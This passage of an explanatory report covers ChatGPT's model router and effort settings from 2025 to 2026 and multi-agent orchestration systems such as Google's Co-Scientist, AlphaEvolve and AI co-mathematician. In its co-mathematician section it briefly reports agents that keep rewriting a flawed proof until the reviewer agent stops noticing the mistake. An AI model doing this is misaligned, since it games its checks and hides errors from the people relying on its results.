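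The formula uses the share of messages, but Altman's figures give the share of users, so they cannot be entered directly. If every user sent ten messages a day, and those who used a reasoning model did so for only one of them, a rise from 1% to 7% of users would mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of messages. The mean cost would then increase by about 5%. If the same people sent most of their messages to the reasoning model, the increase would be much closer to 50%. Altman's figures show that the router, or the attention around the launch, introduced many more people to reasoning models, but not how much this cost OpenAI.

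### Manual modes return within days

GPT-5's router malfunctioned on launch day, according to AI News' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. OpenAI had also, without warning, made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o, o3 and several other models, and many users wanted the old ones back.

Within about a week OpenAI added a menu with three modes. "Auto" kept the router, "Fast" always used the quick model, and "Thinking" always used the reasoning model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that Altman expected most people to want Auto. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying users and let them see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

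Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. Doubling λ, as in the mortgage example, would have this effect. But the complaints do not prove that OpenAI did this, because a router that misjudged the difficulty of questions would produce the same experience. OpenAI had, however, cut the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make. After they complained, it raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week, beyond which ChatGPT switched them to the mini model.

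William Falcon, the chief executive of the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dated from around 2018. He added that outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had also used routing, because OpenAI's models are closed. Other developers may therefore have used routers before OpenAI, though OpenAI may have been the first to advertise one to the public.

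### Routing for safety

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use of the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided this for each message separately, then returned to the user's chosen model. Many users had noticed because the switch replaced GPT-4o, whose style they liked. ChatGPT named the active model only if users asked.

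At first ChatGPT's router sent messages that showed acute distress to a reasoning model. On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, training it to recognise and respond to distress. OpenAI said in its release notes that GPT-5 Instant now handled such messages as well as the reasoning model did, so ChatGPT would send them to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply. The router therefore no longer had to switch models for these messages, at least when the user was already talking to GPT-5 Instant.

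### Free users lose the router

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for people on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription then available only in some countries. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said in its release note that it made the change "to maximize choice", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Free users could already choose a reasoning model, so the change reduced their options.

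Other explanations appeared in the press. The Decoder, drawing on a *WIRED* report, cited an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told *WIRED* that, according to user feedback, Free and Go subscribers preferred the standard chat. Users' dislike of waiting could explain both accounts.

The Decoder and Gizmodo also cited the cost of reasoning as a factor. This is a reasonable inference from the price of computation, but neither had a statement or document from OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

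The change also stopped ChatGPT from routing distressed users on these plans to special models. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on its safety tests than earlier models had. As in October, OpenAI was relying on training instead of switching users to another model.

### An optional setting for subscribers

Paying users kept the router longer, but OpenAI made it less prominent. In March 2026 it replaced the menu with three choices: Instant, Thinking and, on some plans, Pro. The router became a setting under "Configure" called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of OpenAI's release note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting was already on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto.

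The menu offered a version called "Latest", which The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* identified as 5.4. But according to OpenAI's notes from that month, the newest Instant model was GPT-5.3 and the newest Thinking model was GPT-5.4. OpenAI was still releasing the fast and reasoning models separately seven months after it had promised to integrate them.

OpenAI also adjusted its models' thinking times. On 10 January it shortened the "Standard" and "Light" settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses, and it accidentally shortened "Extended" as well. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. A user who had kept Extended selected would have received less reasoning for over three weeks, even though the model and the label stayed the same. In its note on these changes, OpenAI warned that thinking times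 are not directly comparable between models because it tunes each one separately.

### One model for quick and slow answers

On 6 August 2026, almost a year after GPT-5's launch, ChatGPT began giving Plus and Pro subscribers both Instant responses and deeper reasoning from the same model (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The model was an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models. Subscribers could use a slider to choose how much it thought before answering.

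Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the three, and a "Think" button that gave it more time. They also had a single model for both kinds of answer, although a weaker one.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, one token at a time, before it writes its reply. Every token requires another pass through the network, so the amount of computation depends heavily on length. If a model writes 2,700 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply, it produces 3,000 tokens in total and uses roughly ten times as much computation as it would for the reply alone, although the weights are the same. OpenAI has not explained how the slider controls the length of reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol. It trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to reason for a shorter or longer time depending on the effort level given in a line of their instructions.

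A single model can save less money on easy questions than a router can, because it can only skip the reasoning, while a router can also use a smaller network. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol or of the Instant model it replaced, so outsiders cannot calculate the difference.

OpenAI said it made the change so that when someone moved from Instant to a higher effort level, the answer would seem to come from the same model taking more time. Separate models had their own tone and style, which was also why some users had noticed and resented the switch away from GPT-4o.

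OpenAI did not describe how it had combined the two roles. It had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July as its "flagship reasoning model", and the August version replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI most likely tuned the reasoning model for everyday conversation and ran it at low effort for quick replies. The reasoning model would then have replaced the fast one without OpenAI needing to merge two existing networks.

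OpenAI reported that, in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Because the test compared a newer model with an older one, it does not isolate the effect of integration. That would require comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with a router over two models of the same generation, and OpenAI has not published such a test.

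### The end of automatic switching for subscribers

For a few more weeks, Plus and Pro users could still have ChatGPT switch automatically from Instant to Thinking, until OpenAI retired the feature for them on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Because GPT-5.6 Sol now handled both, switching would have changed the model's effort but not the model, so it was no longer routing as defined earlier.

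According to OpenAI's October help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro users could not change the thinking level by asking ChatGPT to "think harder", although in August 2025 OpenAI had offered almost the same words as a way to get the reasoning model.

OpenAI had therefore achieved half of Altman's February 2025 plan, since most of the thinking levels now ran on one model. ChatGPT no longer judged which level a question needed, so most of the other half had been given up. A model may still reason for longer about a hard question than an easy one at the same level, but the user has to set the level. Someone who leaves the slider on Instant can get a poor answer to a difficult question without learning that a better one was available.

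### The choices that remained

On 7 October OpenAI moved paid plans to GPT-6. By the end of that month, according to the same help page from OpenAI, the levels in ChatGPT's ordinary Chat mode worked as follows when a subscriber selected GPT-6:

| Thinking level | Model | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | GPT-6 Sol | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Medium and High | GPT-6 Sol | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
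| Extra High | GPT-6 Sol | Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Pro, Business, Enterprise |

Moving the slider from Extra High to Pro, the highest level, replaces Sol with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's more powerful GPT-6 model. In 2025, GPT-5 pro had run on the same model as GPT-5 Thinking, while the fast model was separate. Unlike Sol, Astra could not build calculators, diagrams or other interactive elements into its answers in Chat.

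OpenAI announced in its release notes that Free and Go users would move to GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for those plans at the end of the month. The rollout may have been slow, or OpenAI may not have updated the help page.

ChatGPT also continued to switch models automatically in some situations. It moved subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 at Medium once they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Users who reached the limit for Sol's thinking levels might continue with "another available model", which OpenAI did not name. Such fallbacks had existed since GPT-5's launch, and OpenAI sometimes left the replacement model out of the menu. GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, introduced in July 2026, was available only as a fallback.

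When OpenAI ended the other automatic switching in September, it said ChatGPT could still change models or levels "for safety purposes", but it did not specify what would trigger a switch or which model would answer.

Companies on the Business plan kept an automatic option, a setting called "Higher intelligence" that controls whether ChatGPT can add thinking when the user has selected Instant. With GPT-6, both levels run on Sol, so the setting adjusts effort within one model.

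OpenAI had meanwhile introduced a new division between its products. It tuned the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats and offered it only in Chat. The coding agent Codex and Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks, kept a different version under the same name, even though all three now shared a desktop app.

In Work, a slider can also hide a choice of model. On 26 October, OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to Work and Codex and warned that some users might see Terra at Medium effort among Work's standard power settings, in place of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. For these users, moving the slider one step could change both the model and its effort.

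ChatGPT Voice ran on separate models called GPT-Live. From September, these models could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches or harder reasoning questions.

### November and December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra for Work, Codex and the API on 17 November. Six days later, the company began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for Chat on the paid plans, as Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports. OpenAI had again tuned the Chat version for everyday conversation and left the models in Work and Codex unchanged. It did not announce GPT-6.2 Astra for Chat, so the Pro level probably stayed on GPT-6 Astra.

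OpenAI also planned to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, as part of a general plan to retire models two generations old and free computing power for newer ones. The $200 Pro plan would then need a new fallback to replace GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes subscribers who considered GPT-5.6 better than its successors at writing or security research, and one who intended to cancel. As with GPT-4o, some people relied on a particular model and did not see a newer one as a replacement.

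### Effort settings at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google offered quick and slow answers in one model before OpenAI did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could reply at once or after extended thinking, and developers could set a maximum number of thinking tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 added named effort levels that November. In April 2025, Google gave developers a similar token limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash and let them set it to zero. Gemini 3 Pro used named levels. Both companies still offered several sizes of model, so users had to choose both a model and an effort level. Both also had fallbacks. For example, when Anthropic's filters for weapons-related content stopped a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the user could continue it with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky.

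## Systems in which one model directs others, 2025 to 2026

An orchestrator keeps making decisions until the job is finished, whereas ChatGPT's router chose a model once for each message and left it to answer alone. Google, Anthropic and Amazon have described orchestrator systems since 2025, and Google has published the most detail. In several of these systems, the "agents" are largely the same model with different instructions.

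### Google's Co-Scientist

In February 2025, Google announced Co-Scientist, at first called the AI co-scientist. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia, and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses with suggestions for testing them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Supervisor that directs six kinds of agent. All of them ran on Gemini 2.0 models in the study. They differ in their prompts and the tools they can use.

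- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
- The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards obviously bad ideas without searching the web, checks the rest against published work, and can break a hypothesis into assumptions and examine each one separately.
- The Ranking agent runs a tournament between hypotheses.
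- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that duplicates can go and close rivals can meet in the tournament.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones. It leaves the originals alone, so a bad revision can't damage a good idea.
- The Meta-review agent looks for faults that keep recurring in the reviews and adds advice about them to the other agents' prompts.

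The Supervisor keeps statistics, such as how many hypotheses still need a review and whether new ideas are doing better than revised ones. It uses them to decide which agent gets computing time next and when to stop.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players will know. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard Elo system, the expected score of A against B depends on the difference between their ratings R:

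E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. A new hypothesis facing one rated 1,400 has an expected score, E_A, of 0.24. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win would add about 24 points, compared with 16 for a win over another newcomer. The Ranking agent compares the two hypotheses to decide the winner, and simulates a longer scientific debate first if they are among the leading ones.

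Across 203 research goals, ratings rose on average during the run, but Co-Scientist assigned those ratings itself. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank its answers to 11 questions against those of three single models. The experts did not know which system had written each answer. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The four systems' ranks must average 2.5, so this was a narrow win, and the sample was small.

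Tests that removed or changed one component at a time had mixed results. The Reflection agent benefited greatly from web search. It rated other researchers' published ideas 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without search and 2.38 with it. The Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 70.9% to 75.4%. The Meta-review agent barely helped on a version of the same test, raising a measure of how well reviews predicted correct answers from 0.629 to 0.634.

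### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's ideas

Laboratory tests provided a more independent check on Co-Scientist. It searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five of its 30 leading candidates to test on cells, and three inhibited the cells. Some of the candidates already had supporting evidence, so the researchers next asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

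| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the TK6 control cells, which might allow a dose that kills the cancer and spares healthy tissue. A dose that stopped HL-60 or MOLM-13 cells, however, would have harmed the control cells first. In MOLM-13 cells, five of seven drug combinations worked better than the same drugs used separately. Three did in KG-1a cells, and only two did in both.

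In a study of liver fibrosis, Co-Scientist proposed three targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. In a third study, it had two days to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis was that the pieces attach to the tails of different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had already discovered this but had not yet published it. The result is impressive, although the question was chosen by people who already knew the answer.

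The leukaemia results also relied on human work. A clinician spent under an hour writing the goal for the drug combinations and about three hours choosing which suggestions to test. The results therefore show that Co-Scientist can give experts a useful shortlist. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that tests on cells in a dish can't show whether any of these drugs would help a patient.

### AlphaEvolve

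AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on problems where a program can score each answer, so it needs no debates between agents. Ordinary software directs the system, which keeps a collection of computer programs and improves them by a process modelled on natural selection. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes four parts: software that assembles prompts, a group of Gemini models that write programs, evaluators that run and score them, and a database that selects programs for later prompts.

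Its best-known result concerns multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Any method of this kind with R multiplications has the same form. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix, A, and multiplies it by a weighted sum of the entries of the second, B:

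m_r = (Σ u_r,i · a_i) × (Σ v_r,j · b_j), for r = 1, …, R

Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products:

c_k = Σ w_r,k · m_r

To find a faster method, a program has to find weights u, v and w that give the right answer for every pair of matrices, with R as small as possible. It can start with random weights and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve didn't adjust the weights directly. It rewrote the program that did, as follows:

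1. The researchers supplied a bare skeleton of such a program and an evaluator.
2. The software put some of the better programs so far into a prompt and asked for an improvement.
3. A Gemini model proposed a change to the code, for example to the way the weights start out or the way the program measures its error. The faster Gemini Flash supplied many ideas and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplied better ones.
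4. The evaluator ran the new program and scored it by how few multiplications it could manage.
5. The database stored the program and its score, and the cycle began again.

After 15 changes of this sort, the program found a method that needs 48 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check the result without relying on Gemini by multiplying out the 48 products and seeing whether they give the right answer.

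The importance of AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4x4 matrices is more debatable. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) pointed out that the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications on real matrices. Later the same month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that objection. Davis also noted that methods that are much faster in theory already exist for very large matrices, although they are completely impractical.

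Davis thought it was wrong to call AlphaEvolve an agent, since it doesn't act on the world, and even more wrong to call it general-purpose. He saw no evidence that it would be useful in science outside mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) has since reported that the system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting one type of error by 30%, and designed quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the previous error. These are Google's own figures, but they are the kind of evidence Davis found missing. He is still right that AlphaEvolve isn't general-purpose, because it needs a problem that a program can score.

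In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and examined which models it needs. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its calls cost so much less that it could beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that included a weaker one, possibly because it suggested different ideas.

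Google's cloud customers can now choose several models to write programs in AlphaEvolve and set the share that each one writes, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026.

### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, goes back to using models as reviewers, because research mathematicians usually can't write a program that scores a half-finished proof. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a harness for standard Gemini models with no special training. A small number of mathematicians had access to it.

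The system's agents form a hierarchy. The user talks to a project coordinator, which first asks questions until they agree on the goals. The project coordinator then starts several workstreams, each with its own coordinator, which starts sub-agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents exchange messages and save their work in shared files. Many run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those that attempt proofs can use Gemini Deep Think. The system is not connected to AlphaProof or AlphaEvolve, Google's more specialised systems, although Zheng and colleagues point out where these would be useful.

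The harness doesn't let a coding agent declare its program complete until the program passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the tests. Every reviewer must approve a workstream's final report. If a coordinator can't get that approval, it must escalate the problem, and the user sees a warning.

Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. A group is a set of elements that can be combined according to certain rules, and mathematicians often describe one by listing generators and equations. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any single equation makes the group infinite.

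The project coordinator started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. In one workstream, a sub-agent's computer search found two descriptions that lack the property. This doesn't settle the question, because the same group may have another description that has it. The coordinator submitted a report anyway, and a reviewer noticed a method that might prove the statement. The coordinator switched to that method and wrote up a proof, but a reviewer found a gap in it.

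Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever, and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The answer is yes, and finding it took both the agents and Lackenby. He thought the system worked best for people who already know the area.

Reviewers that are language models can also fail. Sometimes an agent that can't repair an argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer notices the mistake, which people then find hard to spot too. In other cases the author and reviewer never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues call this a "death spiral", and early users learned to recognise it.

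### Two scores on FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, with funding from OpenAI. Tier 4 is its hardest level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by one of the contributors, describes the problems as ones a professional mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Each answer can be marked without reading a proof.

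Epoch ran the test of the co-mathematician, and Google's developers did not see the problems. The system had up to 48 hours for each problem and could not ask a person for help. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), the highest score at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was based on, had scored 19%. The 23 included three problems that no previously tested system had solved, though the co-mathematician missed two that others had solved.

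Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the parallel workstreams, the enforced reviews and the tools. They may well be right, but the test can't separate the effects of these from the effect of extra computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's usual harness, which has a Python interpreter and a token limit. The co-mathematician had no token limit and could also use Deep Think and search the literature.

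Some of the tools clearly helped on Google's own set of 100 research problems. In a question about tilings, the co-mathematician turned the main step into a logic puzzle and solved it with an existing program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried to solve that step by theoretical reasoning, which was much harder.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and the co-mathematician took different versions of the test, so their scores do not show that a better model had made orchestration unnecessary. In June, Epoch had replaced the problem set with a corrected one of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The co-mathematician's 48% may be too low, because it would have lost the mark for correctly solving any problem whose old answer was wrong.

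Astra is also a newer and stronger model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the tools and computation available to a system affect its score. A fair comparison would test Astra on the corrected problems both alone and in a harness like the co-mathematician's. However, Astra's score of 97.6% leaves almost no room for a harness to improve it.

### Anthropic's Research feature

Anthropic added a Research feature to Claude in April 2025 and explained its design that June in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent reads the request, plans the work and starts several sub-agents, usually three to five, which search at the same time. Anthropic reported that a version with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in an internal test.

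For the cargo-bike request, the lead agent might assign one sub-agent the large manufacturers, another the small ones and a third the online shops. It gives each a goal, a format for its answer, advice on which sources to use, and limits to stop it from repeating the others' work. Each sub-agent searches, reads the results, decides what to search for next, and sends back its findings when it is done. The lead agent reads the findings and either starts more sub-agents or writes the report. A citation agent then matches the report's claims to their sources.

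The lead agent saves its plan outside its context because a long job can exceed the context's 200,000-token limit, and the plan might otherwise be lost. The sub-agents also save space in that context by returning short summaries instead of the web pages they read.

Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent system, Research, used about 15 times as many. Early versions of Research sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic corrected this with rules in the lead agent's prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

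The checks were looser than in Google's systems. The lead agent judged whether the findings were sufficient, and the citation agent connected claims to sources, but no reviewer had to approve the report. The lead agent had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole process.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Robots give the clearest example of a model directing other models that can do something it can't. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER (embodied reasoning) 2 in July 2026. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, takes text, images, video and audio, and produces only text, so it can't control a motor directly.

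A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does that part, turning camera images and an instruction into movements. Many humanoid robots divide the work this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Google released VLAs in the same family, including one that can control a whole humanoid and a smaller one that runs on the robot itself (Google DeepMind, 2026).

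In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain how a developer connects ER 2 to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The developer lists the VLA, or the robot's own navigation software, as a tool, as she might list a search engine. She then streams video and sound to ER 2, which selects the next action and writes a tool call. In one demonstration, someone asked Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, for a snack. ER 2 called Spot's software to make it walk and move its arm, and Spot fetched some popcorn.

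ER 2 checks the work by watching it, estimating how far a task has progressed and identifying when it should stop, such as when a cup is full of coffee. Google tested the first ability by having it place video frames in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. This was better than the other models Google tested, but ER 2 was still often wrong about how much of the task remained. It did better at identifying the key moment, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second, which is accurate enough for a task with a light bulb but rather long when filling a cup.

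Google also tested the planning separately from the movement by having ER 2 direct a real VLA, a simulated one, and a person operating the robot by remote control. If a task fails with the VLA but succeeds with the person, the VLA probably caused the failure. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three cases.

ER 2 can also divide a job among robots with different bodies. A wheeled robot may be better indoors, for example, and a humanoid better on rough ground. Google showed Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 working with Franka's F3 Duo, and described how robots can hand over a task through a shared understanding of it. Hansen and Xu do not explain how the robots exchange that information, or what happens if their assessments of whether a step is complete conflict. Developers can use ER 2 through the Gemini API or, in private preview, on Google's enterprise agent platform.

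### Alexa+

Amazon's Alexa+, announced in February 2025, uses orchestration in a product for the home. Amazon says it groups the assistant's abilities into "experts", each a set of systems, programming interfaces and instructions for one type of task, such as controlling lights or playing music. An expert in this sense isn't necessarily a model, and the term is unrelated to the experts in a mixture-of-experts network. Amazon also describes a router that chooses among models, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude.

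In Amazon's example, a user's oven breaks, and Alexa+ finds a repair company through the website Thumbtack, logs in, arranges a visit and reports back. Amazon has published less about this system than Google and Anthropic have about theirs. It hasn't explained in comparable detail which model makes the plan or how Alexa+ checks that a booking went through. Alexa+ evidently combines a router with an orchestrator, but outsiders can't tell how much of the work each one does.

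### Protocols for tools and agents

Each of these systems has to connect a model to whatever it directs. If developers wrote a separate connection for each pair of assistant and tool, ten assistants and 100 tools would need up to 1,000 connections. With a common standard, each assistant and each tool has to support the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A bike shop, for example, could offer its stock list through an MCP server, a small program that answers requests in the protocol's standard format. A user could then ask an assistant whether the shop has a certain cargo bike.

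1. The assistant's harness connects to the server and asks which tools it has.
2. The server returns a list. One tool is called "check_stock", with a sentence that describes it and a note that it needs a product name and a city.
3. The harness adds this description to the model's context.
4. The model writes a tool call that names "check_stock" and gives the product and "Berlin".
5. The harness sends the call to the server, which looks in the shop's database and returns "3 in stock, €4,200".
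6. The harness adds that result to the context, and the model writes its answer.

The server doesn't need to contain any AI. It does what it is asked and returns a result.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, is for cases where the other side has to make its own decisions. Suppose the user now wants the bike delivered, and a delivery company has its own agent. That agent publishes a card, a short file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. The user's assistant reads the card and sends a message asking the agent to deliver one cargo bike from Berlin to Potsdam by Friday. The delivery agent creates a task with an ID number, marked "working". It then needs to find out whether the building has a lift, so it changes the status to "input-required" and asks the assistant. The assistant replies under the same number, and the delivery agent completes the task and returns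 a booking confirmation.

The assistant receives no information about which model the delivery agent uses, or whether it uses one at all. This is deliberate, because companies want their agents to cooperate without showing each other their software. The two protocols also work together. For example, the delivery agent could use MCP to look up its own vans.

### Different models and copies of one model

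The word "agent" can refer to a model with abilities of its own or to another copy of the same model with a new prompt.

| System | What directs | What it directs | What checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Gemini 2.0, as Supervisor | Gemini 2.0 in six other roles | Gemini 2.0 as reviewer and judge, then scientists |
| AlphaEvolve | Ordinary software | Gemini models of different sizes, all writing programs | A scoring program |
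| AI co-mathematician | Gemini coordinators | Gemini sub-agents, including Deep Think | Gemini reviewers, code tests, the user |
| Research, as tested in 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | The lead agent and a citation agent |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | ER 2 | Separate action models and robot software | ER 2, by watching video |

These systems differ in whether the director could do the other component's job, given enough time and the same tools. ER 2 couldn't, because it produces text and the robot needs movements. The Supervisor in Co-Scientist probably could, since it is the same model as the Ranking agent. Claude Opus 4 could certainly do the searches it gives to Sonnet 4. Biomni, the biomedical system described earlier, falls in between, because some of its many tools contain trained networks.

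When the parts are copies of the same model, the benefit has to come from separate contexts, parallel work or a choice among many attempts. A better model also improves the whole system. Gottweis and colleagues expect Co-Scientist to benefit from newer models with no retraining of its agents, so Google would have to replace only the underlying model.

The drawback is the risk of shared weaknesses described earlier, which could contribute to the false agreements between authors and reviewers in the co-mathematician. A scoring program like AlphaEvolve's doesn't have this problem but can have other faults, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of scoring program strongly affected the quality of the results.

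Errors can occur when one model hands work to another. ER 2 might instruct a VLA to pick up "the cup" when there are two cups on the table, and the VLA could pick up the wrong one. Combining specialized models can still be worthwhile. Georgiev and colleagues used three of Google's systems in turn on a geometry problem. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think proved that it was correct and worked out a formula for its size, and AlphaProof wrote the proof in Lean. The researchers passed AlphaEvolve's result to Deep Think themselves, so people did part of the orchestration.

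## Whether several agents outperform one, 2025 to 2026

Several agents tend to outperform one when a job divides into independent parts, and to do worse when each step depends on the last. Controlled tests suggest that much of the reported advantage of agent teams comes from extra computation. This makes the AI co-mathematician's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro hard to interpret, since only Gemini had a token limit.

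### Anthropic's 90.2% improvement

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude's Research system, which uses several agents, outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic gave only this relative figure, not the two scores behind it. Scores of 57% against 30% would produce about the same figure, as would 19% against 10%.

One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided the companies among its sub-agents and found the answers. The single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. This task suits a team because the search for one company's directors doesn't depend on the results for another.

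A multi-agent system uses almost four times as many tokens as a single agent, by Anthropic's averages. Anthropic did not report how many tokens each system used in this test, but it wrote that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens". It based this on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95%.

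A fairer test would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team. That may be difficult, because a single agent's context fills up with the pages it has read. Separate contexts could therefore be useful because they let a team use more tokens, even if its agents have no abilities that the single agent lacks.

### The agent-scaling study

A group from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT ran a much larger comparison. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first tested 180 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. A 2026 revision added two benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. They compared five designs:

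- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
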